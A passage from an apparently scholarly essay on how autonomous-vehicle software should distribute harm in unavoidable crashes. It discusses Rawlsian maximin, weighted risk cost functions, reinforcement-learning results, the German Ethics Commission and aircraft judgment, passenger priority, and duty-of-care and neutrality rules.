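Even perfect estimates do not determine which path does the least harm. In this invented example, the car must choose between two paths that endanger different people.

| | Path A | Path B |
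| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to each person at risk | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Highest for any one person | 0.20 | 0.30 |

A planner that minimises the total takes path B. One that minimises the highest individual risk takes path A. Both rules reduce harm in some sense, so developers need a further rule about how to distribute it. (Whether a car may sacrifice one person for several is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

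If the same choice came up a thousand times, path A would cause 400 units of harm in total and path B 300, so anyone equally likely to be any of the three people would be safer if every car took path B. This argument for minimising total harm is weaker if the same kind of person, perhaps a cyclist, is usually the one on path B, because that group would then bear extra risk to make others safer.

### Protecting the worst-off

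*A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (Leben, 2017) defends a rule that gives priority to the person in the worst position. The rule comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. Rawls thought they would use maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. Leben applies this to people who do not know whether they will be the passenger or a pedestrian.

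The Philosophical Disquisitions blog post *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) describes software that estimates each person's chance of surviving on each path the car could take. The software finds the lowest chance on each path, then takes the path where that lowest chance is highest. If two paths tie, it compares the next-lowest chances, and so on. If every comparison ties, it chooses between them at random.

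In the post's example, a car can brake but still hit four pedestrians, or swerve into a wall and probably kill its passenger. The last column below shows the total expected deaths.

| | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brake | 0.99 | 0.05 | 3.81 |
| Swerve | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.03 |

The lowest chance of survival is 0.05 if the car brakes and 0.01 if it swerves, so the car brakes under Leben's rule, even though braking leads to nearly three more expected deaths than swerving. It would still brake with 40 pedestrians in the road instead of four. If the two chances were swapped, it would swerve, although the expected deaths would hardly change. The choice therefore depends on a difference of four percentage points, which no software could estimate reliably in an emergency.

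Keeling (2018) argues in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* that we have reason to reject Leben's answer. The economist John Harsanyi made a more general objection, which *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* mentions alongside Keeling's. He disputed that people behind the veil would use maximin. He thought they should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the best average outcome. In the example, someone with an equal chance of being each of the five people would have a 79% chance of surviving if the car swerved and a 24% chance if it braked. It's hard to see why a self-interested person would choose braking.

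Leben replies that every moral rule produces some counterintuitive results if followed consistently. He also points out that Rawls's veil hides nearly everything people know about themselves. Rawls meant it to hide even the odds of ending up in each position, which makes extreme caution more reasonable. But in a crash, the software has data showing that there are four pedestrians and one passenger. Ignoring this data needs its own justification, and Rawls's argument about the basic structure of a society doesn't obviously provide one.

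Maximin seems more plausible as one consideration among several. Used this way, it can stop a planner from putting one person at great risk for a slight reduction in total harm, without requiring the planner to protect the worst-off person however many extra deaths result.

### Combining the rules

Some researchers have built planners that can use more than one moral rule. de Moura, Chatila and Evans, in *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, compared three moral policies in software that switched to them only when it detected a dilemma. Geisslinger and colleagues instead built several principles into a cost function that scores every path, whether or not there is a dilemma, and later planners have reused their formulas.

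Besides the cap on acceptable risk described in the first section, their planner uses four principles. The first is the average risk to everyone involved, which ranks paths in the same way as the total. The second is equality, which the planner measures as the average difference in risk between each pair of people. In the two-path example, with all three people included, the scores are:

| | Path A | Path B |
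| --- | --- | --- |
| Average risk | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| Average difference between people | 0.133 | 0.200 |

If the planner used only these two principles and weighted them equally, it would add up each column and take path A, which has the lower total (0.267 compared with 0.300). If equality had less than half the weight of average risk, it would take path B, so the developers' choice of weights determines who is put in danger.

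The third principle also protects the worst-off, but unlike Leben's rule, it uses only the greatest possible harm and ignores how likely that harm is. Suppose the risk of 0.20 on path A is a 25% chance of harm of 0.8, and the risk of 0.30 on path B is a 60% chance of harm of 0.5. This principle favours path B because 0.5 is less than 0.8, even though the highest individual risk is on path B. Developers can soften the effect by raising the harm to a power, such as squaring 0.8 to get 0.64.

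The fourth is responsibility. The planner discounts the risk to people who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. If a driver ran a red light and the software assigned 40% responsibility, an expected harm of 0.30 to that driver would count as 0.18 in the total. The discount can never reach 100%, so the driver's safety always counts. The planner also slightly discounts the risk to drivers of heavy vehicles, regardless of how they behave, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road.

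Geisslinger and colleagues hope the discount will discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars just because they know the cars will stop. They acknowledge that software can't easily distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for her life. The discount also reduces the protection of someone who may have made only a small mistake.

Giving weight to equality can also lead the planner to endanger people needlessly. Compare a path that puts one person at a risk of 0.10 and two others at no risk with a path that puts all three at 0.10. The first has an average risk of 0.033 and an average difference of 0.067. The second has an average risk of 0.10 and no difference. With equal weights, both paths score 0.10, so the planner has no reason under these two principles to spare the other two people. With slightly more weight on equality, it would choose to endanger all three.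 Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection, because equality can improve when some people become worse off and nobody benefits. Developers could avoid the problem by first excluding any path that is worse for somebody and better for nobody than another available path.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) also criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they object that it takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict, as the two-path example shows. A weighted sum always produces a decision, but it doesn't justify the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues don't claim to know the right weights, and think all road users should agree on them.

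### What happened in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes from cities, country roads and highways. The "ethical" planner weighted its principles equally, the "selfish" one counted only the risk to the automated car, and the "standard" one ignored risk. The other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the researchers left out responsibility.

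Most risks were close to zero, so the researchers looked at the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both planners that considered risk did better than the standard one. The ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed others to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants because they are more easily injured.

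In the collisions that occurred in the simulation, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of collisions. The similar harm weakens the case for the ethical planner. Fewer injuries would be better evidence than a lower risk estimate, because a planner that minimises its own estimate of risk will naturally score well on that estimate.

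Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that risk also depends on what each road user can perceive. A driver who cannot see the automated car in a blind spot can predict its movements less well than it can predict theirs. In one simulated merge, their planner moved the car into a narrow gap when others could predict its path well, but slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the next vehicle when they could not.

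Averaging the automated car's perspective with other people's worked better than considering only other people's. The purely altruistic version put the car at much more risk without consistently making others much safer than the averaging version did. At T-junctions, the egoistic version covered 52.3 m on average, the averaging version 51.7 to 52.0 m, and the altruistic version 46.4 to 51.2 m, so averaging barely reduced the distance travelled. But 547 of the 683 scenes were at T-junctions, so the overall results mostly reflect one kind of manoeuvre.

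### Learning to avoid harm

A developer can also let the software learn how to limit harm. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) describes EthicAR, a system trained in a simulation through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The system earned points for making progress and driving smoothly. It also accumulated a separate risk score, which combined average risk, equality and the worst possible harm.

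One study set a limit on total risk instead of giving risk a fixed weight. Whenever the car exceeded the limit during training, the penalty for risk rose until the car drove more safely. The moral choice is then how much risk to allow, which is probably easier to discuss in public than the weight of a term in a cost function.

EthicAR trained on 1,300 scenes recorded in real US traffic, for the equivalent of about 42 hours of driving. Dangerous moments were so rare that the software could easily have learned nothing from them, so Li and Okhrin had it replay them more often. They then tested it on 75 new scenes. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

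| What the training counted | Risk to the automated car | Risk to others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No separate risk cost ("standard") | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Only the automated car's risk ("selfish") | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk ("ethical") | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Compared with the standard version, the ethical version reduced the risk to others by 82%, but the selfish version also reduced it by 75%. A car that avoids collisions to protect itself also protects the people it would have hit. The difference between the two versions is small compared with how much the results varied from scene to scene.

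The standard car also used a simpler learning method. When Li and Okhrin added a risk penalty to that method, the risk to others was practically the same in selfish mode (0.164) and ethical mode (0.158). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from considering collision risk at all, and less from considering other people's share of it.

They suggest that protecting others makes the car itself safer too. This was true with the two stricter limits, but with the loosest, the selfish car was at lower risk (0.025 compared with 0.031). The training method also matters a lot, because a car can be trained on a good principle and still not learn it. In a version without memory of earlier moments, the ethical car put others at more risk than the selfish one did (0.213 compared with 0.158).

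In one scene, on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic, the standard car tried to squeeze past a cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind them. In another, the standard car had to turn left across the path of another vehicle. It let the other vehicle go first but approached so aggressively that at one point it was 0.4 seconds from a collision.

The points Li and Okhrin assigned also rank harms. The car gained 25 points for arriving and lost 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 15 for leaving the road and 10 for hitting a vehicle. Penalising leaving the road as heavily as hitting a pedestrian fits poorly with putting life above property, although the separate risk limit partly offsets this and leaving the road can also injure people. Developers who choose such numbers to make training work may not notice that they are also making a moral judgment.

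*The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) uses human preferences to set the weights for a car's decisions. People compared pairs of responses to 200 scenes in which a crash was imminent. A statistical model turned their choices into scores, and the software learned to drive in ways that scored well. The researchers built one version that minimises casualties and another that keeps the car on course. With this method, engineers don't have to invent the weights, but 200 scenes cover very few of the situations on real roads, and people may be wrong about which path would injure the fewest people.

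### When the estimates are wrong

All these methods depend on predictions that can be badly wrong. The Ethics Commission wrote in 2017 that technology could not yet reliably assess the impact of an accident, at least not in the way textbook cases assume. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that their prediction network often predicted physically impossible movements with too much confidence. They replaced its output with a simpler prediction whenever the predicted acceleration was too high.

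The method of calculating risk can also miss some dangers. Li and Okhrin's published formula gives a collision probability of zero unless the outlines of the two road users overlap at their most likely positions. A path that passes a cyclist with 10 cm to spare therefore counts as perfectly safe, even though a slight wobble could cause a crash. Geisslinger and colleagues account for uncertainty about where others will go, but not for the possibility that the sensors have missed somebody.

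Modest errors in the estimates can change the decision. In the two-path example, if each estimate could be off by 25% in either direction, the total for path A could be anything from 0.30 to 0.50 and the total for path B from 0.225 to 0.375. These ranges overlap, so path A might be the better one.

Defenders of harm avoidance can reply that a rough estimate of harm is usually better than none. This is right if the errors are random, because choosing the path with the lowest estimate will still tend to reduce harm over many cases. Consistent errors are more serious. If a system recognised children later than adults, it would underestimate the danger to children on every path, and a more careful rule for distributing harm would not correct this.

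### Putting injuries on one scale

Anyone who writes a formula that adds up harms has to decide how a broken leg, a brain injury and a death compare. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to decide whether death is worse than a severe lifelong injury. Their scale gives the probability of an injury that is at least serious.

But this scale doesn't rank death above other serious injuries, so it treats every injury above the threshold as equally bad. If one path carries a 30% chance of a serious fracture that will heal and another carries a 20% chance of death, the second has the lower risk on this scale. A planner that minimised total risk would therefore choose the path that might kill someone.

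Developers could count the fracture as 0.2 and death as 1, which gives 0.06 for the first path and 0.20 for the second. Five fractures would then count as much as one death, and people will disagree about that ratio. Transport authorities already use such comparisons when they decide which dangerous junctions to rebuild first. A developer could use the same official values, so that it at least does not choose its own.

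Alternatively, the planner could minimise the risk of death first and consider other injuries only to break ties. This avoids having to decide how many fractures are as bad as one death, but it raises the same problem as with the dog. Any reduction in the risk of death, however tiny, would outweigh any number of broken legs.

### The helmet problem

Even with accurate estimates, a planner that minimises total expected harm can steer a car towards the person who took more care. Suppose a car must steer towards one of two motorcyclists and has a 90% chance of hitting the one it steers towards. The rider with a helmet would suffer harm of 0.5 if hit, and the rider without one would suffer 0.8. The expected harm is 0.45 with the helmet and 0.72 without, so the planner steers towards the rider wearing one. Leben's rule gives the same result, because the rider without a helmet has the lower chance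 of survival.

The philosopher Patrick Lin made this example well known. Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes him as saying that such software "seems an awful lot like a targeting algorithm". He makes the same point about cars with a good safety record, such as Volvos, whose owners would become preferred targets.

Riders might stop wearing helmets to avoid being the target, as Reason's *Applied Philosophy* suggests. If enough of them did, a rule that minimised harm in each crash could increase it overall. Leben answers a similar objection by arguing that dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit are rare, while safety precautions help in every other crash. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that among a million riders, helmets prevent 40 deaths a year in ordinary crashes, and an automated car has to choose between two riders once a year. A rider who gave up the helmet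 would then increase their risk of dying in an ordinary crash by far more than they reduced their risk of being targeted.

The unfairness remains even if nobody changes their behaviour. A careful rider would be in more danger because of the helmet, and every car would follow the same rule. IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, published an essay on the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu's argument that crash software could lead to structural discrimination, a form of indirect discrimination. Human drivers swerve in all directions in an emergency, so they don't consistently disadvantage one group, but software that always chose to hit the better-protected person would.

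The car could choose between the riders at random, but in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, Lin finds it troubling to leave a life to chance when there may be reasons to prefer one option. A simpler solution is to leave helmets out of the harm estimate, much as the neutrality principle excludes age. Geisslinger and colleagues' formula has no term for helmets, so their planner would treat the two riders alike. In the example, a car that ignored helmets and hit each rider half the time would cause an average expected harm of 0.585 instead of 0.45, which is 30% more, but this kind of crash is very rare.

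The formula does include mass, which raises a similar problem for cars. If an empty automated car weighing 1,500 kg hits a stationary car at 50 km/h, the other car's speed changes by 30 km/h if it weighs 1,000 kg and by about 21 km/h if it weighs 2,000 kg. The planner would therefore choose to hit the heavier car, and its owner could complain about being punished for buying a safer car.

This complaint is weaker than the motorcyclist's because a helmet protects its wearer without endangering anyone else, whereas a heavy car's extra mass protects its occupants partly by making collisions worse for the people it hits. Developers therefore have a reason to count mass but ignore helmets, although the owner of a Volvo that is safer because of better airbags could object on the same grounds as the motorcyclist.

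## Whether a car may sacrifice one person to save others

Suppose a car that can no longer stop is heading for three people. It could steer aside, but would then kill one person who was in no danger. A planner that minimises total harm steers aside. Anyone who defends that choice has to accept offsetting lives, the idea that saving more people can justify the deaths of fewer.

Most people surveyed want the car to save the larger number. Most German legal scholars think the constitution forbids offsetting some lives against others. The leading case on this question concerns hijacked aircraft.

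### The aircraft judgment

In January 2003, an armed man hijacked a small aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He eventually landed and surrendered. After this and the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the armed forces shoot down an aircraft if somebody meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it.

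Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, partly because of limits on using the military at home. The reasoning relevant to cars concerns human dignity, which the German constitution makes inviolable. The Court held that if the state shoots down a hijacked aircraft, it treats the helpless passengers and crew as "mere objects" in an operation to save others and denies the value that every human being has.

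The Court also considered several arguments for the law:

- Passengers might be said to accept the risk when they board. The Court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- The passengers might be doomed anyway. The Court replied that dignity does not depend on how long a person has left to live, and that people on the ground can rarely be sure that nobody on board will survive.
- The state has a duty to protect the people on the ground. The Court agreed, but held that the state may use only means that the constitution allows.

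The Court did not object on grounds of dignity to shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers, because they had created the danger and could end it at any time by turning away.

Applied to cars, the judgment suggests that software must not steer at an uninvolved person to save others, however many they are. But the comparison is imperfect, because in the aircraft case the hijackers were the threat, and the state would have killed the passengers to save people on the ground. A car that cannot stop is itself the threat to everyone on either path, so it is in the position of Foot's tram driver, who in her view should do the least injury possible.

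### Lowering everyone's risk in advance

The main argument for counting lives relies on the fact that developers write the software before anyone is in danger. The Ethics Commission reasons that a rule to minimise the number of victims could respect human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. Even the people later killed under the rule would have benefited from that lower risk. The Commission compares this with compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk of infection but harms a few people, whom nobody can identify beforehand.

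Kirchmair makes a similar argument. He describes road users as a community that shares a hazard and imagines them choosing a rule behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they will be in the larger or smaller group.

A hypothetical example shows how much such a rule could achieve. Automated cars get into 100 emergencies, each with three people on one path and one person on the other, and the car kills everyone on the path it takes. In 50 of the emergencies the car is heading for the three people, and in the other 50 it is heading for the one.

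| | Car keeps its course | Car always spares the larger group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths among people in groups of three | 150 | 0 |
| Deaths among people who are alone | 50 | 100 |
| Total deaths | 200 | 100 |

If the cars keep their course, each of the 400 people has a 50% chance of dying. Under the other rule, someone who is equally likely to be any of the 400 has only a 25% chance, and so has an excellent reason to want that rule.

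But deaths among people who are alone double, from 50 to 100. The argument therefore works only if everyone is equally likely to end up in either group, and real road users are not. Under the rule, a person's risk of dying is the share of their emergencies in which they are alone. The risk falls from 50% to 10% for someone who is alone in a tenth of them, and rises to 90% for someone who is alone in nine tenths. Motorcyclists usually ride alone, and many people walk home alone from a late shift, while parents out with two children are seldom in the smaller group.

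The vaccination comparison fails at the same point, because a doctor can exempt a patient known to react badly to a vaccine, but a motorcyclist can't opt out of what other people's cars do.

A defender of the rule could reply that we should judge automated driving as a whole. If the cars prevent most of the crashes that now injure motorcyclists, then motorcyclists will be much safer than they are today, even if the rule goes against them in a rare dilemma. This is a good reply to a motorcyclist who would prefer human drivers, but not to one who wants the same cars without the rule.

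The Chinese legal scholar Cai (蔡) objects to the argument's starting point in *碰撞困境中自动驾驶的刑事正当化理论剖析*, a 2022 article on when criminal law can justify such collisions. The argument's supporters contrast the developer, who decides in advance, with the human driver, who decides on the spot. Cai replies that the law has also settled in advance what a human driver may do in an emergency. If not knowing the victims made it acceptable to program a car to sacrifice some people to save others, it would also make it acceptable for the law to let drivers do the same.

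The aviation law had the same feature. When parliament passed it, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked aircraft, and the same person might fly one day and work in a tower the next. The Court still rejected it. Kirchmair answers that people on the road face similar risks, unlike the passengers on a hijacked plane and the spectators in the stadium it is heading for. This may be true of road users on average, but his answer again depends on the risks being similar, and the lone motorcyclist's risk is different.

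### Why the German Ethics Commission could not agree

The Ethics Commission uses both arguments on one page of its report. It says that lawmakers should observe the 2006 judgment. It then says that cars differ from the aircraft case, and gives the argument from equal risk. But it refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It holds that it is always wrong for an automated car to kill somebody, and that nobody has a duty to die for others.

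Finally, it allows that a different decision may be right when several lives are already under immediate threat and the only aim is to save as many innocent people as possible. The members could not agree on this and asked for further studies. Rule 9 reflects the split. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable".

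Kirchmair rightly finds the passage confusing, but one can draw a fairly consistent rule from it. Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches four people walking side by side. If it steers left, it hits only one of them, who was in its path anyway, so nobody is worse off than if the car had kept its course. Steering at a fifth person on the pavement would make her worse off, because she was safe. On this reading, developers may program the car to hit fewer of the people already in its path, but not to hit anyone outside it.

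Even this modest rule fits awkwardly with the judgment that the Commission endorses. Saying that the walker on the left was in the car's path anyway is close to saying that the aircraft's passengers were doomed anyway, an argument the Court rejected. She might have jumped clear if the car had kept its course, just as the passengers might have overpowered the hijackers. The cases differ because every path the car can take endangers at least one of the four people, whereas the state could have left the aircraft alone.

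The Commission also doubts that anyone can write a satisfactory rule for such cases. According to Rule 8, a human driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully but might not be to blame. Courts make that judgment afterwards, from the circumstances of one emergency, and the Commission thinks developers cannot readily turn it into a general instruction.

### Comparing probabilities instead of lives

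Kirchmair thinks the aircraft case is misleading because shooting down a plane means deliberately killing everyone on board, and their deaths are almost certain. A car's software might count the people on each path, but it can't reliably predict whether the car will hit them or whether they will survive. In his view, a planner that chooses the path with fewer people is often comparing chances of avoiding harm rather than offsetting lives against each other.

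Kirchmair finds some support in a decision of the European Court of Human Rights on the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in gas to overpower the hostage-takers, and the gas also affected the hostages. The court held that this use of potentially lethal force did not in itself violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of survival. The gas was also meant to save the people it endangered, as he concedes, whereas a person on the pavement gains nothing when a car steers at her.

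Uncertainty matters morally, but less for a developer than for a driver. Everyone who drives to work imposes a tiny risk of death on strangers, and hardly anyone thinks this violates the strangers' dignity. Suppose that keeping course gives each of three people a 40% chance of dying, while steering aside gives one other person a 40% chance. In any single emergency, steering aside will probably kill nobody. But the developer knows that over 1,000 such emergencies it will kill about 400 people who were not in danger, even if nobody can say who they will be. Keeping course would kill about 1,200.

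The Federal Constitutional Court treated uncertainty as another reason not to shoot. Fighter pilots can see little of what is happening inside another aircraft, so a minister who gave the order would be acting on suspicion. Similarly, a car that steers at one person because its software wrongly detected three others endangers her without saving anyone.

Kirchmair suggests that the state's duty to protect life might favour sparing the larger group even if the smaller group's death is almost certain. His argument about probabilities cannot support this, because little uncertainty is left, so he has to rely on the argument from equal risk.

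He also points out that the number of victims matters in other areas of law. For example, the law of war allows some attacks that kill civilians if the deaths are in proportion to the military advantage. But this is poor evidence about traffic, and the Court expressly limited its reasoning to the use of force outside war. He quotes a more telling remark from Eric Hilgendorf, the criminal lawyer who chaired the Commission's working group on unavoidable harm. Hilgendorf suspects that people can maintain that one life weighs as much as infinitely many only while such decisions remain "textbook fictions".

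### Passengers against outsiders

Besides comparing numbers, a car could choose between people by favouring its occupants. In 2016, *Car and Driver* published an interview from the Paris motor show with Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver assistance systems and active safety at Mercedes-Benz. According to WGBH (2016), the magazine quoted him as saying, "Save the one in the car," and reported that the company's future Level 4 and Level 5 cars would give priority to the people they carry.

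His reason had more to do with certainty than with loyalty to customers. Morris (2016) reports his argument that a car could sacrifice itself, but nobody knows what will happen next to the people it saves, so it should save those it can save with certainty. According to Inverse, he also thought the question might become moot because automated cars would mostly avoid crashing.

Daimler, then Mercedes's parent company, soon claimed that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo and left out some of his words. Its statement, published in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, said that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that the company's engineers concentrated on avoiding dilemmas. According to Morris, the company also said that the law in Germany and other countries did not allow it to favour one life over another.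 Germany later adopted a requirement, nicknamed the "Mercedes rule", against putting people outside the car second, but neither this rule nor Daimler's statements establish what a Mercedes would do in a dilemma.

The argument from certainty also favours passengers less often than one might expect. Developers know more about how well their car protects its occupants than about almost anything else in a crash, and they often know that it protects them well. In an invented example, hitting a wall at 40 km/h might give a passenger wearing a seat belt a 2% chance of dying, while hitting a pedestrian at that speed might give the pedestrian a 20% chance. A car designed to save the people it could be surest of saving would steer into the wall, because the passenger would already be fairly safe.

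A better argument for protecting passengers rests on trust. They have given up control of the car, and somebody has accepted responsibility for them, often for a fare. *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a preprint on Chinese law, opposes letting software weigh lives, but it states that the car and its operator owe the occupants a duty of care and that no such legal relationship exists with pedestrians. Some of the Chinese scholars whom Cai discusses go further and rank the duty to protect users above the duty not to hit others, even when the others outnumber the users.

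In the United States, the claim about pedestrians would be wrong, since the model traffic code requires every driver to take due care to avoid hitting them. The argument from trust is also insufficient. A taxi driver has special duties to a passenger too, but they don't entitle him to save her by driving onto a crowded pavement. Cai objects that ranking users first discriminates against everyone else, because the law would then give less protection to people who don't use automated cars.

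Defenders of passengers can also appeal to self-preservation. The Ethics Commission holds that nobody may require a car's user to sacrifice their own life. It imagines a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to drive over the cliff to spare them, but if software makes that choice, somebody else has decided that the driver should die. German criminal law can excuse people who harm a stranger to save themselves or someone close to them.

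But such an excuse makes allowance for fear and attachment, and a developer in an office feels neither for a future passenger. Kirchmair thinks that companies have no right to make such life-or-death decisions. Cai reverses the argument from trust, reasoning that passengers who rely on the car to behave lawfully must also accept dangers that it may not lawfully pass on to others.

### Who should bear the risk

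Cai himself thinks the danger should stay with whoever brought it about. If an obstacle appears or the brakes fail, the car and its passengers must bear the danger and may not shift it onto an uninvolved person. He applies this even to an automated school bus carrying 40 pupils that can miss an obstacle only by killing one pedestrian on the pavement, and finds no justification for killing her. If another person's behaviour causes the emergency, the car may protect its passengers even if doing so kills that person.

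This fits the widely shared idea that people who put a heavy, fast machine on the road should not make others suffer for it. The Ethics Commission likewise states, in the last sentence of its rule 9, that those who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who don't.

It is hard to decide who created a risk. The pupils on the bus are hardly more responsible for an obstacle than the pedestrian is. Cai also applies his rule to people who caused the danger without breaking any traffic law. In Millar's tunnel case, the child who trips and blocks the entrance causes the emergency, so Cai's rule would presumably allow the car to sacrifice the child to save its adult passenger. Many people would reject that, with good reason, because causing a danger is different from being to blame for it.

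In Goodall's scene at the crossing, the distracted driver caused the danger. Neither the automated car's passengers nor the pedestrian did anything wrong, but one side has to bear the risk. Goodall asks whether the car may expose its passengers to a small risk to protect others from an equal or greater one. A rule based on who created the risk can't settle this question.

### Following the duties drivers already have

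In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) propose a way to avoid counting lives or ranking passengers against outsiders. The group includes Stanford engineer Chris Gerdes, who worked on the proposal with engineers at Ford. They argue that US law already defines what drivers owe one another. Drivers must take reasonable care, which includes swerving if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. They may sometimes break a traffic rule to prevent greater harm. But neither the traffic code nor appeal court decisions require them to work out which crash would be best for society.

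The proposal turns this into three rules, in order of priority:

1. The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It actively avoids harm, and may break a traffic rule if it cannot otherwise avoid an imminent collision.
3. In all other situations, it follows the traffic rules.

The motion planner applies the duty of care as a minimum distance to other people and objects, which varies with speed, road surface and the kind of road user. Anyone or anything closer than this is an "imminent hazard". The planner tries to avoid hitting the hazard, but must not bring anybody else inside the minimum distance.

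Suppose a pedestrian suddenly steps out on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line, goes round her and returns to its lane. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will still hit her. The planner doesn't estimate whether the people in the oncoming vehicle would suffer only bruises, because the rules count any collision as harm, whatever its severity.

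D'Amato and colleagues admit their principles do not guarantee the best outcome. In the earlier example, if nobody on the alternative path had done anything wrong, their car would keep its course in all 100 emergencies and 200 people would die instead of 100. In return, the car would not endanger anyone just for being alone. Gerdes tells Stanford HAI that a manufacturer whose car took one life to save five would probably face significant liability. He also thinks people who follow the rules would have nothing to fear from cars that follow the principles.

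The proposal's moral argument is that individual rights take priority over the general good. D'Amato and colleagues cite Thomson's paper on the trolley problem in support, but she allowed the bystander at the switch to do much the same thing that their rule forbids a car to do.

Gerdes speaks of settling the conflict with the person who created it, but the detailed rules also cover emergencies that nobody caused, such as when a fallen tree is the imminent hazard. The car then brakes and may hit the tree, but it does not swerve toward anyone, so its passengers bear the danger, as Cai also wants.

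A failure of the car itself can also create the hazard. If its brakes fail and a pedestrian is on the crossing ahead, the car may not steer at somebody else to spare her, even though she was following the rules.

In other cases, the proposal gives no clear answer:

- **People on both sides.** Three pedestrians step out on the left and one on the right, and the car cannot miss both. All four are hazards, and the rules do not say whether to spare the three. The question of numbers is back.
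- **A wall.** The general principle forbids moving closer to other objects as well as other people, which would stop a car from swerving into a wall to spare a child. But the requirements for imminent collisions mention only other road users. On the strict reading, even an empty car would have to hit the child.
- **Danger from another vehicle.** The planner measures distances from its own car. At Goodall's crossing, pulling into the free lane brings nobody too close to the automated car, so the rules seem to allow it even though the other driver may then hit the pedestrian.

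Much also depends on the size of the minimum distance. Suppose that swerving round a pedestrian carries a 2% chance of touching an oncoming car, while staying in lane carries a 90% chance of hitting the pedestrian. The rules forbid the swerve if it would bring the automated car within the minimum distance of the oncoming car, but would allow it if the developer had set a slightly smaller distance. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overly cautious distance can rule out manoeuvres that would have prevented a crash.

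Gerdes's later talk, *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, proposes a simple model for turning "reasonable" care into engineering terms, which leaves developers some freedom. Two companies could therefore follow the same principles, and whether the pedestrian survives could depend on which company made the car.

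## Forms of moral neutrality and the objections to them

A developer who doubts that anyone should rank the people on the road may prefer software that doesn't take sides. At least five designs are arguably neutral. The software can ignore who people are, always make the same manoeuvre, draw lots, follow a setting that the car's owner selects, or learn from human drivers without any moral rule. These designs can respond differently to the same emergency, so a developer who promises neutrality still has to choose between them.

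### Ignoring who people are

The most familiar form of moral neutrality ignores personal characteristics, such as age, sex and physical condition, when comparing people at risk. Developers can implement it by omitting these traits from the harm estimate, as Geisslinger and colleagues did with age and gender. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) who sat on the German Ethics Commission, defends it in TUM's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. He says that human dignity is inviolable, so nobody may program a car with a rule like "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame".

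This design also has a practical advantage, because a wrong guess about somebody's age cannot tip the choice against them.

A developer who programs a car to ignore people's ages still has to decide how it should weigh the number of people harmed and the severity of their injuries. Lütge accepts programming that reduces the number of casualties, but adds that severity matters too, since a car should graze several people rather than kill one.

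Personal characteristics are also hard to separate from ordinary facts about traffic. Young children are less predictable than adults, so a car that anticipates movements well has to recognise children. The developer can stay neutral by using age to estimate where somebody will go, but not to decide how much their injury counts. This is fairly simple if separate programs predict movements and score paths, but hard to guarantee if one neural network does both.

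### One fixed manoeuvre

The software could instead make the same move, most obviously braking hard in lane, whenever every path would harm someone. Davnall recommends braking because of tyre grip and missing information, but it also has some appeal as a form of neutrality. If the software never compares the people on different paths, it can't favour any of them. Lütge applies the idea to a case like the Commission's hillside road, with a sheer drop on one side and a child ahead, where he says the car can only brake as well as possible.

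In that case the child is in danger and the driver is fairly safe. If a boulder blocked the road and the child stood on the verge, the same rule would put the driver at risk. The rule will often, though not always, favour the people in the car, because pedestrians get hurt mostly when they are in front of a car, and hitting a pedestrian rarely kills anyone inside.

A human driver who stays on course might say that they merely let people die, whereas swerving would have meant killing someone. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, argue that a programmer cannot use this defence, because the programmer decides in advance whether the car stays on course or swerves. A programmer who has the car continue into several pedestrians, when it could have hit one passer-by instead, has deliberately chosen the larger number of deaths.

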